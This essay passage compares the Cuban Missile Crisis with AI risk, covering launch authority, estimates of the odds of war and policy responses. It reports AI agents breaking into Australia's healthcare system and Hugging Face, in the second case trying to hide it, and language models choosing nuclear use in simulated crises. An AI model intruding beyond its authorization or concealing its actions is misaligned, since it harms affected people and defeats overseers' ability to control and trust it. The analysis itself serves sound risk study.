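The leaders' caution mattered less if officers in Cuba had been given authority in advance to use their weapons. After the Cold War, people often assumed that they had. The Harvard Gazette (2007), for example, reported that Soviet field commanders could have fired their short-range nuclear missiles without further direction from the Kremlin.

The evidence is weaker than that and consists largely of a draft order of 8 September 1962, which would have let General Issa Pliyev, the Soviet commander in Cuba, use these weapons against an American landing. Nobody signed or sent it. Radchenko concludes that Pliyev "probably" never had the authority, and warns that a lot depends on that word. Morgan thinks Pliyev had it at first, but agrees that Moscow held it by the time of the crisis.

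But officers without the authority to launch nuclear weapons might still have been able to do so. Khrushchev had also forbidden his forces to shoot down U-2s, and on 27 October they shot one down. General Nikolai Beloborodov, who was in charge of the nuclear warheads in Cuba, moved some of them closer to remote units to save time if orders came. Stern writes that at least one base commander secretly moved warheads to his own site without permission. The Soviets had also placed three cruise missiles near the American naval base at Guantánamo, with warheads about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. According to Morgan, these warheads had no security devices, and a lieutenant and a couple of technicians could have launched them.

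An officer who shoots down a spy plane or moves a warhead against orders will not necessarily fire a nuclear weapon against orders, and none did during the crisis. But no officer had to face an American invasion. Beloborodov later wrote that the invaders would have outnumbered the defenders ten to one in conventional arms, and that only tactical nuclear weapons could have stopped them.

### Would it have come to an invasion?

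Much of the danger therefore depended on what Kennedy would have done if Khrushchev had held out a few more days. Morgan says Kennedy intended to order air strikes and an invasion, and had told the military to be ready on 29 or 30 October. Morgan thinks an invasion would probably have led the Soviets to use nuclear weapons in Cuba and the Americans to respond with their own, though he considers a full nuclear exchange between the two countries less likely. Glaeser (2025), in *Driving Toward Nuclear War*, agrees that Kennedy would more likely than not have invaded, and attributes this to domestic politics. Both American parties had competed since the Second World War to sound more anti-communist, and a president who left the missiles in place would have lost votes.

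The evidence on the other side is that Kennedy arranged a fallback through the United Nations on the last evening, which a president determined to invade had no need to do. The fallback makes invasion look less like the automatic next step, and it suggests that Glaeser underrates how much political damage Kennedy was prepared to accept. It doesn't prove that he would never have attacked, since Khrushchev could have refused the fallback too.

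Theodore Voorhees, the lawyer who doubts the B-59 story, goes much further in *The Silent Guns of Two Octobers* (2020). The other October is that of 1961, when some sixty American and Soviet tanks faced each other at Checkpoint Charlie in Berlin. Kennedy and Khrushchev ended that standoff within hours. Voorhees thinks they ended the missile crisis the same way, because each personally controlled the dispute and felt free to overrule his advisers. In his reading, the quarantine was a sign of caution, the nuclear alert made clear to Khrushchev how much danger he was in, and both men then rushed to offer generous terms. He writes that the horror of nuclear war "virtually guaranteed" a quick settlement.

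In Smithsonian Magazine's *Learning from the Missile Crisis*, a reporter who covered the crisis for the New York Times concludes, like Voorhees, that the superpowers were never as close to nuclear war as they insisted. But Cockburn (2021), in *Defensive, Not Aggressive*, thought Voorhees's book unlikely to disturb the consensus that the world had been on the brink.

In his reply, Stern, who like Sherwin had helped Voorhees find a publisher, accepts that Kennedy would never have chosen nuclear war but doubts that the crisis was under control. The Soviet embassy in Washington had no direct telephone or radio link to the Kremlin. It sent coded messages by Western Union, whose bicycle couriers sometimes stopped for a snack, and a message could take eight to twelve hours. Stern writes that if the thirteen days could be repeated a hundred times, it is "all but inconceivable" that they would bear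 out Voorhees's confidence.

Stern is right about this. Voorhees shows that the leaders wanted peace and could settle quickly once they decided to, but that doesn't prove they were certain to avoid war. Fear did not make everyone careful, since Castro knew there were nuclear weapons in Cuba and proposed using them.

### What the two sides actually disagree about

These historians disagree less than it may seem. Serhii Plokhy wrote in his Spectator article that the story of Kennedy's wisdom is "only half true" and that, "more than anything", luck saved the world. Yet *Another Book on the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Arms Control Wonk's review of Plokhy's own history, found convincing his argument that Kennedy's and Khrushchev's shared fear of nuclear war had saved the planet. Plokhy can consistently hold both views, just as Sherwin could call both the leaders' restraint and luck necessary. Arkhipov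 could not have stopped a war that Khrushchev wanted, but Khrushchev's good intentions might have come too late if a submarine captain had started one.

So the real dispute is about how likely war remained once both leaders wanted to avoid it. It involves two different probabilities, which people often confuse. One is the chance of war if no lucky event had intervened. The other is the chance of war as someone might have estimated it beforehand, without knowing whether luck would help. If a lucky event always prevents war, the two are related like this:

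P(war) = P(no lucky event) × P(war, given no lucky event)

Suppose that, without a lucky event, the chance of war was 60%. The luck reading is then true. But if such an event happens half the time, the overall risk of war is only 0.5 × 0.6, or 30%. If it happens nine times in ten, perhaps because navies usually put a second senior officer on a flagship, the risk falls to 6%. Sherwin could therefore be right about the role of luck even if the odds had favoured peace all along. The statecraft reading requires the chance of war without the lucky event to be below half, and Voorhees needs it to be close to zero.

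Political scientists disagree in a similar way about nuclear crises in general. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) describes a debate between scholars who regard the threat of nuclear use as generally remote and others who look for ways a crisis could get out of leaders' control. *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (Pauly and McDermott, 2023) counts both accidents and leaders' failures of self-control among the sources of risk. *Facing Nuclear War* (Lebow, 2023) uses counterfactuals to argue that the risk of unintended escalation was higher than people generally assume.

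The French political scientist Benoît Pelopidas is more concerned with what people learned afterwards. In *The unbearable lightness of luck* (2017), he argues that confidence in our ability to control nuclear weapons is itself a danger. He challenges the assumption that the weapons automatically frighten leaders into caution, and uses French sources to show how a nuclear-armed state can come away from the Cuban crisis overconfident. This is a good reason not to treat the peaceful outcome as proof of skill, but it doesn't establish how large the risk was.

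### What were the odds?

The best-known estimate is Kennedy's. Sorensen reported that the president later put the odds of the Soviets going to war at between one in three and even. The Harvard Gazette instead attributes that range to historians judging in hindsight, with an estimated 100 million deaths. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, is usually credited with a much lower estimate, about one in a hundred.

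Kennedy's and Bundy's estimates differ more than thirtyfold, even though the two men sat in the same meetings. They may not have been estimating the same thing. Kennedy's figure is for war, which could in principle have stayed conventional, while people usually quote Bundy's as the chance of nuclear war. Both men also lacked facts that historians now have. Kennedy didn't know about the short-range nuclear weapons his invasion force would have faced, which should have raised his estimate, or about Khrushchev's order of 22 October, which should have lowered it.

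When American and Soviet veterans of the crisis met in Moscow in 1989, they argued again about how great the risk had been. A participant wrote in the Los Angeles Times (1989) that they disagreed more within the delegations than between them. Hellman, an engineer who wants to apply nuclear reactor risk analysis to deterrence, says the risk is hard to estimate partly because it is unclear what event the probability refers to. A cooling pump either works or has failed, but a crisis can be more or less severe.

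Radchenko refuses to put a number on the risk. Morgan calls this sort of answer "a dodge, a cop-out", because historians can still ask which alternatives were realistic and how probable they were. Morgan gives no number himself, but his argument is stronger, because someone who refuses to estimate a risk still has to decide how much to spend on reducing it.

### What surviving can prove

It is tempting to settle the matter by pointing out that there was no war. This is evidence for the lower estimate, but only weak evidence. Suppose that someone starts out thinking it equally likely that the true risk was one in three or one in a hundred. The world would survive such a crisis 67% of the time in the first case and 99% of the time in the second. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, the belief in the higher figure becomes:

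(0.5 × 0.67) ÷ (0.5 × 0.67 + 0.5 × 0.99) ≈ 0.40

It falls from 50% to about 40%. Surviving ten such crises would be much more informative:

| Risk in each crisis | Chance of surviving one | Belief after one | Chance of surviving ten | Belief after ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 3 | 67% | 40% | 2% | 2% |
| 1 in 100 | 99% | 60% | 90% | 98% |

The long peace since 1962 does not amount to ten repetitions of the same gamble. The world has not had ten such crises, and the later ones took place under different conditions, partly because Washington and Moscow set up a direct line after the Cuban crisis.

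Only survivors can look back on October 1962. If a nuclear war would have killed everyone, anyone looking back would find that the world had survived, whether the risk had been large or small. One way to allow for this is to count the people in each possible outcome who could later ask the question, though philosophers disagree about whether this method is right. Under this method, if a war would have left no one to ask, survival is not evidence either way and the belief stays at 50%. If a war would have left half of them, the belief falls to about 45%. If it would have killed 100 million of the world's roughly three billion people, the belief falls to 40%, almost exactly as before.

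So for a war on the scale people feared in 1962, this selection effect is small. The main problem is that one crisis is only one observation. The details of the crisis are more informative than its ending. When officers shot down a U-2 against orders, they showed the limits of the leaders' control, and that evidence would have been just as clear if war had followed the next day.

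## What does the crisis show about relying on luck with AI?

People who worry about advanced AI were telling the story of B-59 before Sherwin published his book. Searches of the web, news and research papers for the title *Gambling with Armageddon* turn up no work on AI risk that cites it. A less visible book or chapter may do so, but the writers who use the crisis to warn about AI seem to have reached the argument without Sherwin.

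### Arkhipov and the AI safety movement

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit known for supporting AI safety research, gave its first annual award and $50,000 to Arkhipov's family in October 2017. *Future Of Life Award 2017* (2017) quotes the institute's president, Max Tegmark, calling Arkhipov "arguably the most important person in modern history". Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder, said that this century would probably bring technologies "even more dangerous than nukes", and that the world would badly need more people like Arkhipov. Tallinn did not name AI, though it is an obvious candidate given the institute's work.

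Two days later the family appeared on stage in Cambridge with Tallinn and the other founders of a research centre on threats to human survival, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Arkhipov Family awarded Future of Life Award* (2017). The Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford named a room after Arkhipov. The Effective Altruism Forum entry *Vasili Arkhipov* mentions the room and cites the award announcement and a Boston Globe report on the 2002 Havana conference. Sherwin's account of B-59 comes from the same few Soviet officers, so his book and the AI literature are not independent evidence of what happened.

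Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) make the argument most explicitly in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, a long survey for general readers. Their introduction tells the story of B-59. In their version, the captain and the political officer both consented to a launch, and Arkhipov was aboard "by sheer luck". They conclude that luck more than wisdom has saved humanity from nuclear war, and that with AI we should not drift into a situation "where our survival hinges on luck". They give no source for the story, and none of their nearly 150 references is to Sherwin.

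They also claim that any other submarine near Cuba that day would have launched the torpedo. The evidence doesn't support this, since the officer guarding the torpedo on B-130 insisted on permission from headquarters. But their warning depends only on some part of the outcome having been outside the leaders' control, and Soviet officers shooting down a U-2 against orders is better evidence of that than what happened on B-59.

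The historian Michael Bess makes a similar argument that doesn't depend on a single submarine incident. His book *Planet in Peril* (2022) covers fossil fuels, nuclear weapons, synthetic biology and AI, and in its *Introduction* he describes all four as a "special kind of wager" with human survival. According to the summary of his chapter *Nukes for War and Peacetime*, humanity has several times come "hair-raisingly close" to full-scale nuclear war. He thinks even a small chance of losing control of such a technology is hard to justify.

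### From one escape to a policy

These writers make the same argument. Surviving a danger doesn't show that anyone had it under control, and one escape is only weak evidence that the risk was low. If people keep running the same risk, the chance that it eventually harms them grows. They should reduce their exposure before a crisis, because once it has begun it may be too late to do much.

The middle step depends on an assumption that its advocates rarely spell out. If each exposure carries the same independent risk *p*, the chance of at least one catastrophe in *n* exposures is:

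P(catastrophe) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With a risk of 10% each time, this soon approaches certainty. But people may learn from each escape. If they learn enough to halve the risk every time, the total levels off:

| Exposures | Total risk if each carries 10% | Total risk if it halves each time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 41% | 18% |
| 10 | 65% | 19% |
| 50 | over 99% | 19% |

Repeated gambling leads to disaster only if the risk doesn't fall fast enough. Some of the risk fell after 1962. Washington and Moscow set up the hotline, and the United States put electronic locks on more of its nuclear weapons. It also stopped keeping nuclear-armed bombers in the air, though only after two had crashed and scattered radioactive material in Spain and Greenland.

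Even in the better column, almost all the danger comes in the first few exposures, before anyone has learned much. This is the strongest reason to worry about a new technology in particular. Bess describes a case in which scientists checked for a danger beforehand instead of relying on learning from an escape. In 1942, physicists working towards the atomic bomb wondered whether an explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. Hans Bethe calculated that this was "just incredibly unlikely", and more detailed work by Emil Konopinski showed why it could not happen. At the first test three years later, Bethe worried only that the bomb might not go off.

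Nobody has a comparable calculation for advanced AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who compares simply hoping that the danger never arrives to driving towards a cliff and expecting to run out of petrol first.

### AI in nuclear decisions

Some writing that connects AI with 1962 is about the danger AI could pose to the control of existing nuclear weapons. That danger doesn't require AI to escape human control or become more intelligent than people.

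In Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war*, the defence analyst Michael O'Hanlon imagines an AI system in charge during the Cold War. A system trained on the doctrine of 1962 might well have recommended destroying the missiles in Cuba, as most of Kennedy's advisers did. O'Hanlon adds two cases from 1983. In September, Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet watch officer, saw a warning of five incoming American missiles and judged it false, because a real attack would have been much larger. In November, the Soviet Union readied real warheads in response to a NATO exercise, and an American general, Leonard Perroots, advised against responding in kind. O'Hanlon therefore welcomes the 2024 agreement between Presidents Biden and Xi that AI should never have the power to decide to launch a nuclear war. He would extend it to conventional strikes on nuclear weapons, like the one the ExComm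 was considering.

The mathematician Hannah Fry drew a similar lesson at the 2018 ceremony where Petrov posthumously received the same award as Arkhipov. According to the Future of Life Institute's *$50,000 Award to Stanislav Petrov for helping avert WWIII* (2018), she said it is sometimes crucial to keep a human in the loop as algorithms take over more decisions.

The crisis supports this only in part. The advisers who wanted to bomb Cuba and the officers who shot down the U-2 were also human. A list of people who held back at the right moment will make human judgement look good. O'Hanlon concedes that a very good AI system might also have shown restraint, perhaps more than some people would. But AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) cites a King's College London study in which language models turned to nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises. The models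 may behave differently in a real crisis, where people could die, but these results are a poor basis for trusting them with a launch.

The same commentary describes the fear of AI launching weapons as a distraction from more realistic threats. According to *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (Slovic and Lin, 2026), such threats include AI amplifying leaders' mental blind spots, speeding up escalation and overwhelming leaders with information, though a human would still make the decision in each case. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, a roundtable in the Texas National Security Review, lists machine miscalculation and the loss of "human firebreaks" among the dangers. It also says the risks may change as people gain experience with the systems.

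A recent incident resembles what Slovic and Lin fear. In spring 2026 an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a language model to write an intelligence report indicating that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The American military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force. CNN reported the incident in September. Biddle (2026) argues in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* that it could have led to human extinction and deserves more attention than speculation about rogue AI.

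Biddle is right that this was a near miss of the kind that mattered in 1962, in which a mistake low in the chain of command could have started a confrontation that neither government had chosen. Having a human in the loop throughout did not stop the false report from reaching people who were ready to act on it. As with B-59, several more things would have had to go wrong for a boarding party to lead to extinction, and even a fight at sea would probably not have become a nuclear war.

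### When the AI itself is out of control

The other danger comes from advanced AI itself, with or without a link to nuclear weapons. This danger was the background to *How 2026 AI race compares to 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis* (Kennedy, 2026), a long read published by Britain's Channel 4 News during Xi's visit to the United States in September 2026. It describes how autonomous agents made by OpenAI broke into Australia's healthcare system in June and nearly reached private medical records. OpenAI did not discover the breach until August and told the Australian government in September. The company said the agents "took actions we did not intend".

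Zilan Qian, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, asked what would happen if an American AI agent next broke into a Chinese system, or the reverse. Each government would need some way to convince the other that it had not ordered an attack. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing feared that, without trust, neither side could tell a model's malfunction from a deliberate act. American and Chinese officials had discussed a "notification system" for such incidents.

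After Soviet officers shot down the U-2 in 1962, Kennedy's advisers had no quick way to find out whether Khrushchev had ordered it. A government that discovered a foreign AI agent in its hospitals or power grid would face the same question. The other government's claim that its software had acted without orders wouldn't settle the matter, because a guilty government would say the same. A notification system would help most if the two sides had already used it for minor incidents and found each other truthful.

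But better monitoring has to come before such a system, because people can report only what they have noticed. OpenAI could not have used a direct line to warn Canberra in June, because it didn't know about the breach.

### Where the analogy breaks down

Kennedy and Khrushchev agreed that a nuclear war would be a catastrophe, but people still disagree about whether advanced AI threatens human survival. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Lawfare's review calls this thesis unproven and says the danger depends on how hard it is to give AI the right goals, whether an AI with the wrong goals could defeat humanity, and what happens before the first superhuman system exists. According to Siobhan Kennedy, the Chinese regard American executives' warnings of extinction as self-serving and as an attempt to hold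 China back.

The view that statecraft resolved the crisis depends heavily on both leaders having feared nuclear war. Khrushchev wanted to survive, so Kennedy could bargain with him. Two governments that both fear losing control of AI could bargain in the same way. But an AI system with goals of its own might have no reason to share their fear, and then they might not be able to bargain with it as Kennedy did with Khrushchev.

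It was also clear in 1962 what everyone had to prevent, because a government had either fired a nuclear weapon or it had not. AI developers have not agreed on the point at which a system becomes too dangerous, and they could pass it without knowing. Several companies are moving towards that point at once, and a cautious one can't stop the others. AI agents can also act faster than their supervisors can follow. Savitsky needed other men to prepare his torpedo, which gave them a chance to delay or object, but an AI agent may not need anyone's help to act.

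A settlement like the one over Cuba would also be harder to reach in an AI crisis. *Mikko's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a hypothetical crisis in which a Chinese laboratory's AI has learned to improve itself and could reach a strategically decisive level within hours or days, so rivals fear losing permanently. Proving that such work had stopped would be much harder than proving that the missiles had left Cuba. American aircraft could photograph the missiles leaving on the decks of ships, but a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, fit on ordinary storage drives and are easy to copy and hide.

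AI looks safer in one respect. No smaller accident came before B-59 for anyone to learn from, whereas AI agents have already caused several minor incidents. Earlier in the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the American company Hugging Face and tried to hide what they had done. Governments and companies can learn from these failures while the damage is still limited, but they may not do so in time, since OpenAI took about two months to find the Australian incident.

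AI also does far more good than a missile in Cuba ever could, so reducing exposure to it costs more.

### Is the history cherry-picked?

Radchenko, who doubts the B-59 story, objects to this style of argument. In Engelsberg Ideas, he complains that people use the "cherry-picked" warning that "we were just lucky" to support whatever policy they already prefer. He was writing mainly about Russia and Ukraine, but his complaint also applies to AI. An American hawk could just as easily cite Radchenko's view that Kennedy's firmness made later wars less likely, and conclude that the United States should race ahead and dictate terms. President Trump, for example, has said that "whoever wins AI, wins".

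One way to test for cherry-picking is to ask whether someone would change their policy if the story turned out to be false. If the Russian archives showed that Savitsky never touched the torpedo, Hendrycks and his co-authors would presumably still want safer AI. They use B-59 more as an illustration than as evidence, so readers should give it only the weight of an illustration, and the case for caution has to rest on what is known about AI.

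Quillette's *Creators and Destroyers of Worlds* draws the opposite conclusion from the same history. It credits nuclear weapons with preventing another world war and making decades of prosperity possible, and argues that humanity should accept the danger of superintelligence too, for the sake of the cures it could bring. The essay says that giving up superintelligence could mean the loss of more than a billion lives, but concedes that a superintelligence might one day "destroy us all".

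This counts the gains from a gamble that could still be lost, since nuclear war remains possible. A billion deaths is about one eighth of the people now alive, so if the essay's figure is right, an extinction risk above roughly 12% would outweigh the benefit, even without counting future generations. The essay contains no estimate of that risk. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher whom Biddle quotes, puts it at over 10%, which is close to that threshold. The comparison is also with giving up superintelligence for good. Delaying it a few years to make it safer would lead to far fewer deaths, so a much smaller extinction risk could justify a delay.

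A better objection is that systems that look fragile often survive. Someone in 1962 who knew about the overheated submarines, the unlocked warheads near Guantánamo and the embassy telegrams that travelled by bicycle would probably have expected a nuclear war within a few decades, but there hasn't been one. The world may have been lucky, or such a list of faults may make a system look worse than it is, because it leaves out the ordinary habits and second thoughts that keep most faults from doing harm.

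That is a good reason to distrust confident predictions of doom, including those about AI. But it is only partly reassuring, since many of the safeguards that now make nuclear war less likely exist because people took the risk seriously. Radchenko himself considers unauthorised launches "practically unthinkable" today and credits better command procedures. It is also unclear how far eighty years of experience with weapons that only people can fire applies to software that acts on its own.

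### What each reading recommends

The formula for repeated risk helps explain how the two readings of 1962 lead to different policies. On the luck reading, the main aim is to reduce *n*, the number of occasions on which things could go badly wrong, while on the statecraft reading it is to reduce *p*, the chance that any one of them ends in disaster. When the risks are small, cutting either by the same proportion has almost the same effect. Ten exposures at 1% each carry a total risk of 9.6%, and halving either the number of exposures or the risk of each brings the total down to 4.9%.

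For AI, reducing exposure means keeping systems out of places where a mistake could be catastrophic. Hendrycks and colleagues would bar companies from using AI in high-risk settings until they had conclusively shown it to be safe. They would also keep it out of critical infrastructure if shutting it down would be infeasible or extremely costly. Senator Bernie Sanders has gone further and proposed a halt to AI development. Sherwin's conclusion that nuclear weapons create the perils they are meant to prevent gives some support to reducing exposure, but he was writing about weapons, and most uses of AI are not comparable to a missile base.

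The statecraft reading supports hotlines, rules agreed in advance, and leaders with the time and character to use them. The proposed US–China notification system fits this reading, as does the legislation Biddle mentions that would require a "kill switch" for AI systems, which would give someone a chance to stop a system that was going wrong. There may be some room for diplomacy. Evan Medeiros, a former American official, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that China seemed more interested in arms control for AI than for nuclear weapons because it knows it is behind.

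The statecraft policy is risky because nobody can guarantee who will be in charge during a crisis. Kennedy overruled most of his advisers, and a different president might have agreed with them. Radchenko notes that when Vladimir Putin was asked whether he could imagine himself in Khrushchev's place, he answered "under no circumstances". Cutting exposure is difficult because rivals who don't trust one another must agree to limits and find a way to check compliance, so a government that wants such limits needs diplomacy to get them.

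Time to reconsider is valuable whether or not B-59 came close to firing. The quarantine worked partly because it gave Khrushchev days to change his mind. AI companies and governments could create similar delays by requiring a person to approve an agent's most dangerous actions and by testing a new system before connecting it to anything important.
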